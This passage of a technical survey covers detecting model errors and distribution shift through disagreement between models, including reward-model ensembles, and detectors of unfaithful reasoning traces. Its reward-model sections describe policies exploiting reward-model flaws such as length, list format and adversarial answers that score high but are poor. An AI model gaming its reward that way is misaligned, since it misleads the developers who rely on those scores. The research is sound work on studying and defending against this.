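1. Start with a network already trained on the labelled data, and make a few copies.
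2. For each copy, pick a different known class and give that label to every unlabelled image.
3. Fine-tune each copy on the labelled data and its own artificially labelled images together.
4. Keep the version of each copy that had the highest accuracy on held-out labelled images.

Suppose the first copy uses the artificial label A, the second B and the third C. For an ordinary X-ray of class B, only the second copy's label is correct. The other two contradict the many correctly labelled X-rays that look similar, and networks tend to fit such label noise late in training. If training stops early enough, all three copies still predict B. For an X-ray of a new disease, no labelled example contradicts the artificial labels, so each copy soon learns to predict its own.

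The score for an input is the average distance between the copies' predicted probabilities:

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\lVert f_i(x) - f_j(x)\rVert_1.$$

The disagreement score is 0 when all $K$ copies give the same probabilities and 1 when each is certain of a different class. Țifrea and colleagues prove that there is a suitable time to stop training a two-layer network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size and only a limited share of each cluster has wrong labels. In one experiment with photographs of house numbers, accuracy on held-out images began to fall after seven passes through the data, and the copies fitted most of the wrong labels on familiar images only later.

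In the hardest tests, half of a single dataset's classes are known and the other half are new. The table gives AUROCs, with FPR@95 in brackets and new classes as the positives. The middle column shows results for a network trained only to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble of five | Labelled or unlabelled | ERD, three copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 0.92 (31%) | 0.81 (60%) | 0.95 (27%) |
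| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 (61%) | 0.85 (57%) | 0.89 (43%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 (65%) | 0.66 (87%) | 0.81 (59%) |

The comparison with the deep ensemble favours ERD because ERD had seen unlabelled images of the classes it was tested on. Half of those unlabelled images came from new classes, a far larger share than most hospitals would see in a week. The network in the middle column is a fairer comparison because it saw the same images. ERD's advantage over that network suggests that disagreement between classifiers provides information that a plain comparison of old and new data does not. On a set of medical benchmarks, ERD raised the average AUROC from 0.85 for the best competing method to 0.91.

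ERD performed well over a broad range of mixtures, but the unlabelled set needs at least a few examples of the new class. ERD is also unsuitable for immediate decisions about the first patient with a new disease, because the copies must first be fine-tuned on a collected batch.

A later method for training with few labels, *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), uses a similar signal to remove outliers from the unlabelled data. Several classifiers share one feature extractor and learn different biases about the unlabelled images. If their predictions for an image are inconsistent, the method treats it as an outlier.

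### Detectron: a verdict on a batch

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) ask whether a new batch of inputs differs so much from the original data that the model may no longer be reliable. Covariate shift means that the inputs come from a new distribution while the relation between input and label stays the same. They call a shift harmful if there are models that all perform well on the original data but disagree with each other more often on the new data.

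Their method, Detectron, trains a new model $g$ to keep fitting the labelled data $P$ but disagree with the deployed model $f$ on the unlabelled batch $Q$. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(g(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy and, for $N$ classes,

$$\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x)) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x).$$

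The second loss is lowest when $g$ gives the deployed model's label zero probability and all other labels equal probability. With two classes, this is the same as flipping the label. Maximising the ordinary cross-entropy instead would be unstable, since that loss has no upper limit.

Ginsberg and colleagues set $\lambda = 1/(|Q|+1)$, where $|Q|$ is the batch size. If $g$ earns 1 point for each training example it gets right and $\lambda$ for each disagreement, then disagreeing on the whole batch earns less than getting one training example right. In the linear calculation above, this choice leaves the prediction on (1, 1) at 0.98.

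After the first model, Detectron trains another to disagree with $f$ on the inputs where the first still agreed, and repeats this for up to five models. It stops training a model if that model's accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5 points. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one model differs from $f$.

Even a batch of perfectly ordinary inputs will produce some disagreement, because the models are trained on that batch to disagree. Detectron therefore repeats the whole procedure on 100 batches of held-out familiar data of the same size. Suppose a hospital tests batches of ten scans and gets these (invented) results:

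| Scans with disagreement, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar batches, out of 100 | 8 | 20 | 27 | 22 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

At least 95 of the 100 familiar batches have five disagreements or fewer, so the test raises an alarm at six or more. If the models learn to disagree on seven of the ten scans in a new batch, the hospital has good evidence of a shift. Five disagreements would not be enough, even though that is half the batch.

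The alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify which scans the deployed model got wrong. A typical familiar batch also has two or three disagreements. The test can miss a rare problem, too. If a new batch contains nine ordinary scans and one conflict input, the conflict input might raise the number of disagreements from two to three, which is still typical of a familiar batch. ERD also needs a batch for fine-tuning, but it then scores each image separately and can score later images without further training.

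Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that reduced the deployed model's performance: a new collection of CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), and heart-disease records from different countries. The table shows how often each test detected the shift at a 5% false-alarm rate. The entropy versions replace the disagreement count with the entropy of the averaged predictions.

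| Shift | Batch size | Seed ensemble, disagreement | Seed ensemble, entropy | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 68% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 10% | 14% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 13% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 64% | 82% | 100% |

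For ten CIFAR-10.1 images, training for disagreement was hardly better than measuring the entropy of an ordinary seed ensemble. For ten tissue slides, it made an enormous difference. (The heart-disease comparison is less clear, because Detectron used decision trees there and the seed ensembles used neural networks.)

The result on tissue slides has two possible explanations. Seed ensembles may have missed real ambiguity because all their members had learned the same rule. Alternatively, because the new hospital's slides have visibly higher contrast, a network could learn to change its answers only on high-contrast slides. The method would then detect any visible change, including a harmless one. Starting from the deployed model and training only briefly makes such a rule harder to learn, but not impossible. Tests on shifts that leave accuracy unchanged would help decide between the explanations,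 but all three shifts in the main experiments reduced accuracy.

Stopping training early is essential. In a test with 100 images, the gap between disagreement on new and familiar images peaked after about 50 training steps. With much longer training, the models disagreed on nearly everything in both groups, which made the test useless. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest choosing a training budget that makes the models disagree on about half of the familiar inputs.

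The test also depends on how flexible the model class is. If the class is too simple to represent the true rule, the few models that fit the data may all agree and be wrong, so the test misses a harmful shift. If it is very flexible, some models that fit the data will disagree even on inputs close to the training data.

### Monitoring without retraining

Detectron has to train new models for every batch and needs access to the original training data, which privacy rules may forbid. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. D3M trains the original network with a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over the scores for each class. To test a batch, it draws many sets of scores, converts each set into labels, and computes the share of labels that differ from the network's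 usual predictions. The test statistic is the largest share among the draws. Like Detectron, D3M raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a high percentile of its values for familiar batches.

This method samples at random instead of searching for disagreement, and sampling only the last layer produces little variety. Nguyen and colleagues found that most draws agreed with the usual prediction, so they added randomness by sampling each label from the predicted probabilities. As a result, the statistic also responds to ordinary low confidence. If every draw gives a scan a 60% chance of being malignant, about 40% of the sampled labels will be "benign", even though the draws all give the same probabilities.

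D3M still has an important advantage over Detectron. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M detects shifts that reduce accuracy and resists false alarms from shifts that don't. They credit Detectron with only the first guarantee. In tests that included the three datasets above and a large set of hospital records, they report that D3M raised few false alarms on harmless shifts and had detection rates competitive with those of existing methods.

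### DivDis and D-BAT: learning different features

Two other algorithms use disagreement to produce models that rely on different features, so that a developer can choose the right one. D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, trains the models one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The second fits the same labelled data but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input. With two classes, the penalty is

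$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first class. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that two labels drawn from these probabilities differ. If both models give 0.99, the penalty is 3.9. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is only 0.02.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a setting much like the two-feature example. Two yes-or-no features always match the label in training, and the first model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain the features in other combinations, the best second model uses only the other feature.

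DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several classifiers, called heads, at the same time on one shared feature extractor. It aims for statistical independence between the heads' answers instead of maximum disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer still relies on the same feature. The loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big).$$

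The first term makes each head fit the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predicted labels across the unlabelled set. (This differs from the mutual information used to score ensembles, which compares probabilities on a single input.) The third keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix, so a head can't lower the second term by giving every unlabelled input the same label.

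Suppose the four combinations of shape (malignant or benign) and mark (present or absent) are equally common in the unlabelled scans. A head that uses shape and a head that uses the mark then agree on half of the scans, and the mutual information between their predictions is 0. It is 0.69 nats for two heads that always agree, and also for two that always disagree.

DivDis chooses a head by having a person label the inputs on which the heads differ most, much as in query by committee. The default is 16 labels, though one was sometimes enough. On a version of Waterbirds with all the exceptions removed from training, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. The better of two ordinary networks, also chosen using labels, reached only 36.0%. Choosing with labels helps only if at least one of the networks has learned the right feature.

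The advantage is smaller when the training data contain exceptions. With group labels available for tuning, DivDis reached 85.6% on the original Waterbirds data and Just Train Twice reached 86.7%. On CelebA hair colour, DivDis reached 55.0% and Just Train Twice reached 81.1%. Without group labels for tuning, DivDis did better on both datasets.

Neither paper measures how well disagreement separates conflict inputs from ordinary ones. If one head correctly classifies most birds on the wrong background and the other predicts from the background, they must disagree on most conflict inputs. Their disagreement would therefore probably be a useful warning, though the number of false alarms on ordinary inputs is unknown.

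Pagliardini and colleagues tested ensembles on new classes. They trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as unlabelled data, and then tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100. Deep ensembles often gave probabilities above 0.9 on the CIFAR-100 images, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT reduced accuracy on the known classes from 92% to 91.2%.

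### When the unlabelled data contain no conflict inputs

All four methods depend on what is in the unlabelled set. In the two-feature example, suppose every unlabelled input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Training the models to disagree on these inputs changes both of a model's weights by the same amount, so its prediction on (1, −1), where the features conflict, stays the same. If such an input arrives later, the two models will disagree on it no more than two ordinary runs would.

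In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how two methods, D-BAT and DivDis, depend on the unlabelled data. They used Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a digit and a vehicle. In the training set the two always matched, meaning that they indicated the same label. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues varied how often they matched in the unlabelled set and measured the accuracy of the best model each method produced. D-BAT was most accurate when the digit and vehicle never matched, and DivDis when they matched half the time. At other match rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods fell to chance as the match rate approached 100%.

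Each method's loss determines the proportion of conflict inputs at which it works best. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input, which is appropriate only if they are all conflict inputs. DivDis rewards independence between the models' predictions, which means disagreeing on half of the inputs when there are two equally common classes. If 99% of a hospital's new scans follow the old correlation, they are far from ideal for either method, and the hospital may be unable to tell this without labels.

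Unlabelled data from other classes can help, but less. The table shows the accuracy of D-BAT's better model. In the first two datasets, each image combines a digit with a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and only the picture predicts the label at test time. The alternative unlabelled data showed other kinds of clothing or object, or came from another hospital.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Unlabelled data from the test distribution | Other unlabelled data |
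| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue slides | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can disagree with the first without learning another feature. It can keep the first model's rule and reverse its answers on images that resemble the unlabelled set.

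Some newer methods create the inputs that models are trained to disagree on. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method for satellite and aerial images that blurs each training image with a probability of 30%. The method trains several heads to classify the clear images correctly and encourages them to disagree on the blurred ones, which removes the need to collect unlabelled data. But a scan with a malignant shape and no scanner mark is as sharp as any other, so there is little reason to expect disagreement learned on blurred images to carry over to it.

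Training more models does not solve the problem either, because there are too many ways for them to disagree. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy with one type of network was 57.1% with either two or five models. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. They also prove that a large set of models can fit the training data, disagree with each other on at least half of the new inputs, and all be no better than chance.

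When models are trained to disagree on unlabelled inputs, the alternative solutions they learn depend on the network's inductive biases. Changing from the best architecture and pretraining method to the second best reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. Two experiments used the same labelled data but different unlabelled data. In the first, a plain network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. In the second, the plain network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

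### Abstaining when consistent models disagree

Detectron grew out of a theory that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020, which Ginsberg and colleagues summarise. It concerns a classifier that may refuse to answer. The aim is to make few errors on new inputs from any distribution, while refusing few inputs from the training distribution. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives $n$ labelled training inputs and $n$ unlabelled new ones:

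1. Train a model $h$ that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among all models that agree with $h$ on every training input, find the one that disagrees with it on the most new inputs.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of them, refuse every input on which the two models differ, and repeat step 2 with the new inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer only where $h$ and all the models found so far agree.

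The guarantee assumes that the true rule is one of the models in the search. Since $h$ makes no training errors, the true rule agrees with it on every training input. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on those errors, and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm can limit the error without identifying which model is correct because the search covers every model that could be the true rule.

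This argument applies to mistakes that seed ensembles miss because all their members make them. Rejectron searches over every model that fits the training data, including models that training is unlikely to find.

Refusals on familiar inputs stay rare for a different reason. Each model found in step 2 agrees with $h$ on all $n$ training inputs, so it probably agrees on nearly all other inputs from the same source. For models of complexity $d$, the expected disagreement is roughly $d/n$, ignoring logarithms. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, which together refuse up to about $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of familiar inputs. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

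$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n}.$$

With 100 times as much data, the usual error bound for familiar inputs falls by a factor of 100, but this bound falls only by a factor of 10.

The guarantee also assumes two classes, labels without noise and a perfect search over all models. Goldwasser and colleagues carry out each search by training on $n^2 + n$ examples, or about 100 million if $n$ is 10,000. Detectron uses a small $\lambda$ to avoid such a large training set, but its searches are approximate, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

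Nothing limits how many new inputs the classifier refuses. Rejectron allows for every model that fits the training data, including very strange ones. In the two-feature example, with the sign of the prediction as the class, the weights (−10, 11) fit the training data perfectly but predict −0.1 on (1, 0.9). Other models that fit predict a positive number there, so Rejectron may refuse an input that is almost identical to a training example.

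In a later framework, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner accepts or rejects a whole set of new inputs instead of refusing single ones. It must accept a set that comes from the training distribution, and if it accepts a set, the model it returns must have low error on the distribution the new inputs come from.

The same reasoning can estimate how bad a shift is. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the candidate whose disagreement with it rises most on new inputs goes from 4% to 30%, a rise of 26 points. The true rule is one of the candidates, and the model's error is its disagreement with the true rule, so its error can rise by at most 26 points, to 31%. This holds only if the search finds the candidate with the largest rise.

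*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses used for this search, including Detectron's, can fail to find the second model with the largest difference between disagreement on new data and on training data, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Suppose there are ten classes, a kind of input is three times as common in the new data as in the training data, and both parts of the loss have equal weight. Disagreeing on that input would increase the difference. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the second model gives the original label a probability of 1/4 and each of the nine others 1/12, so the original label still ranks first and the models agree. With two classes, the other label would get 3/4 and the models would disagree.

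Marchant and colleagues designed a replacement loss that provably avoids this failure. It produced a larger difference than existing losses did in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, and it made a Detectron-style test better at detecting harmful shifts.

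## Fine-tuned language models and reward models

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict text and takes most of the computing. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task with far fewer examples. Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining just to see which answers change, so the members of a language-model ensemble usually share one set of pretrained weights.

### What can still vary

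Developers can repeat the training stages that take less compute with new seeds. In fine-tuning, the seed sets the order of the examples and the starting weights of any new layer, usually a small output layer on top of the pretrained network.

Adapters further reduce the resources an ensemble needs. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the weight matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble then needs only one copy of the model and several small adapters.

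A probe takes the least compute to train. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether the model's answer is correct. A developer can train thousands of probes, but if they are linear and trained with a penalty on large weights, only resampling the data produces variation, as with other such linear models.

Starting every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained weights can hide ambiguity in the fine-tuning data. In the two-feature example, suppose those weights are (0.1, 0.7). Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so every run ends at (0.2, 0.8) and predicts −0.6 on the conflict input (1, −1). That prediction comes from pretraining rather than the fine-tuning data, but varying the fine-tuning seed won't reveal this because every run gives the same answer.

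Sampling several answers from one model or rewording its prompt takes even less compute, but both test a single fixed model. Like the labels that D3M samples, sampled answers can differ just because the model is uncertain, even if retraining would change nothing. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a computer-using agent has done its task, running the same judge again on the same input changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for paraphrases that reverse a model's preference between two answers. Such a reversal exposes a weakness in that model, but it doesn't show whether a retrained copy would judge the original input differently.

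### A hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

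They then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only compares words will predict that it does. These pairs are conflict inputs, because word overlap suggests one label and grammar another. The table shows the copies' accuracy on five kinds of pair where word overlap suggests the wrong label.

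| What the sentence contains | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Upper limit on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 31% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 48% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 50% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

The last column is $2q(1-q)$, the chance that two random copies disagree if each is independently correct with probability $q$, the mean accuracy. Average disagreement over many pairs cannot exceed this value.

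Disagreement between copies could therefore be a useful warning for the first four kinds but not for passives, where nearly every copy makes the same mistake. The copies agreed almost as much on passives where the shortcut gives the right answer, so agreement alone would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Even on ordinary sentence pairs, two copies disagreed only 6.9% of the time, less than half their error rate of about 16%. All 100 copies gave the wrong label to 526 of the 9,815 pairs, about a third of a typical copy's errors. The dataset's own labels were probably wrong for some of these pairs.

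A local ensemble covers only one basin of the loss, so it might have missed the variation on HANS. Juneja and colleagues later analyzed the same 100 copies and found that those that used grammar and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins (cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, 2023).

### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds, fine-tuned each pretrained model five times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured gender bias in the results. The average bias score per pretraining seed was 0.45 ± 0.11. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, the spread would have been about ±0.05, so most of the variance came from pretraining.

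van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of small language models, to obtain ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose training loss had spiked.

The individual answers were much less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between runs of the same size fell from about 0.7 early in training, when the models had only just begun to give non-random answers, to about 0.5 at the end.

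Average scores also stay fairly stable in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three pretraining seeds for a model with 3 billion weights. The model's average score on a set of ordinary tasks varied by 0.5 points, and its score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score answers by how much people would like them. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual model of these preferences is

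$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Developers use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, to give better answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they leave the policy unchanged, generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score.

Both methods favour answers that score well, including those that do so only because the reward model is wrong. Such errors become more common as the policy moves away from the kind of answer people rated. True quality typically rises at first and then falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. The training process itself drives the reward model's inputs out of distribution.

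Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement as a brake. They trained $k$ reward models with different fine-tuning seeds and gave the policy the reward

$$R(x,y) = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

which is the average score minus a penalty for its variance. They also tried simply using the lowest of the $k$ scores. The table works through three invented answers with $\lambda = 0.5$:

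| Scores from five reward models | Average | Average with penalty | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average ranks the second answer above the first, but the penalty and the lowest score both reverse that order. The reversal helps if the second answer exploits an error in two of the models. All three rules rank the third answer highest, whether it is excellent or exploits an error that all five models share.

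Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human raters so that they would know the true quality of each answer. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of its preferences to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the variance penalty or the lowest score did not lead to over-optimisation, while plain averaging did only when the labels were noisy.

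When they trained the policy instead, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Scores from different reward models are comparable only if they share a zero point. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 2 from one model imply the same preference as scores of 6 and 7 from another. The variance between the models' scores would be large even though their preferences are identical. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

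### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement comes from pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the standard deviation of accuracy within each set of 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points.

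When one reward model selected its highest-scoring answer from many, reward models from other pretraining runs gave that answer clearly lower scores. Models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the selecting model's errors. With 16 answers to choose from, two models from different pretraining runs selected different answers more than half the time. Training a policy on one reward model made the models disagree even more about the policy's answers.

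The next comparison used five-member ensembles that averaged their scores. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues counted how often the selected summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward model (3 billion weights each) | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices, though its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-$n$ sampling on a dialogue task.

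Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as penalising disagreement. The gains are therefore good evidence that combining varied reward models reduces errors, but weaker evidence that their disagreement helps identify unreliable scores.

Adapter ensembles belong in the same group as ensembles fine-tuned from different seeds, since all the adapters share the same pretrained weights. Zhai and colleagues built reward-model ensembles from LoRA adapters in 2023. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even these ensembles use too much memory and computation, and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

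The reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) share even more, because the researchers partly trained one model, attached nine more output heads to it, and treated the ten heads as ten independent reward models.

If separately fine-tuned ensemble members make the same errors, adapters and heads that share a base model probably do too, so their agreement on an unfamiliar input is weak evidence that the answer is right. Strong disagreement between them would still be informative, but an improvement in the policy's answers cannot show how reliably such disagreement appears on unfamiliar inputs.

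### Flaws that every reward model rewards

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed in some cases. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which policies had drifted far from both their starting point and the human preference data, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

- On the dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. It was about 8% in the preference data, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
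- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Policies trained to summarise news accurately wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

The individual reward models pushed their policies in roughly the same direction, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Raters in the Reddit data had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to lengths no rater had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members extrapolate in the same way.

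This partly explains why their conclusions are less optimistic than those of Coste and colleagues. A simulated rater makes true quality easy to measure, but it is also a language model trained on preferences, so it may give high scores to some of the same flaws.

Using different base models in an ensemble might expose some errors that reward models built on the same base share. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the values of reward models differ systematically depending on whether they were built on Llama or Gemma, two families of pretrained models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would probably agree on Llama's biases.

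But different models can share errors. The strongest judges in *OSReward* tended to fail on the same difficult cases, and a majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone.

### Searching for answers that divide reward models

Methods such as Detectron fix the inputs and search for models that disagree on them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do the reverse. They fix two reward models, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and train a policy to write answers that maximise

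$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

provided that $r_1$ rates the answer above the original policy's average. The weight $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, because otherwise the search might find good answers that both models like to different degrees.

In a test with a simulated rater, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data. An attack counted as a success if $r_1$ scored the answer above average while its true score was in roughly the bottom 5%. The search succeeded on every test prompt, compared with 1.3% for a policy that had over-optimised $r_1$. Against three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion weights, it succeeded more than 80% of the time by a looser criterion, with a different reward model as $r_2$. Some successful answers had no punctuation or contained random text.

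Bukharin and colleagues also tested when disagreement indicates a bad answer. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 among the answers found by the search but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, where it was practically useless. The search favours answers that $r_2$ scores very low, and $r_1$ gave them about the same scores as ordinary answers, so a wide gap mostly reflects a low score from $r_2$. The result therefore supports trusting a very low score from a second model more than it supports penalising every small difference between the two models' scores.

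*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes replacing an answer's reward if two judge models strongly disagree about the answer during training. The new reward is the average for the other answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from that answer instead of learning to avoid it.

The answers that the search finds can also improve the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, and a policy could train for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the reward model. However, the search can only find flaws in $r_1$ that $r_2$ does not share, so when it finds none, both models may still reward the same bad answers.

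### Probes and detectors

Developers increasingly use small classifiers to warn them about a language model's mistakes, and these classifiers have the same weakness. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict which of a model's answers are unreliable. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for chance. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

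| Probe | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on several other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention features, one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Attention features, two layers | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| Hidden states, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Hidden states, top layer | 0.54 | −0.14 |

A developer with only familiar data would have no reason to prefer one attention probe to the other, although one of them does worse than chance on new tasks. The probes differ in their number of layers, which is a design choice rather than a random seed, so this is evidence of underspecification in a broad sense. It doesn't show how much changing the seed alone would affect the results.

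Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, did try to measure the effect of the seed. They studied detectors that judge whether a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, reflects how the model actually reached that answer. They altered traces in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or translating them, and counted how often a detector's verdict changed. They then estimated how much of this a new random seed would have caused anyway. (SIFT is their own detector.)

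| Detector | Verdicts changed | Due to the seed | Due to the alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution consistency | 28.2% | 23.2% | 5.0% |
| Biasing features | 31.0% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| Counterfactual edits | 28.0% | 8.4% | 19.6% |
| Instance-level features | 27.0% | 8.1% | 18.9% |
| Hidden states | 25.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| SIFT | 10.2% | 2.8% | 7.4% |

Over 80% of the instability in the first detector, which measures how stable a model's attention patterns are, comes from the seed. For the other five detectors, the alteration matters more than the seed. Mohammad and colleagues nevertheless apply the 80% figure to detector instability in general.

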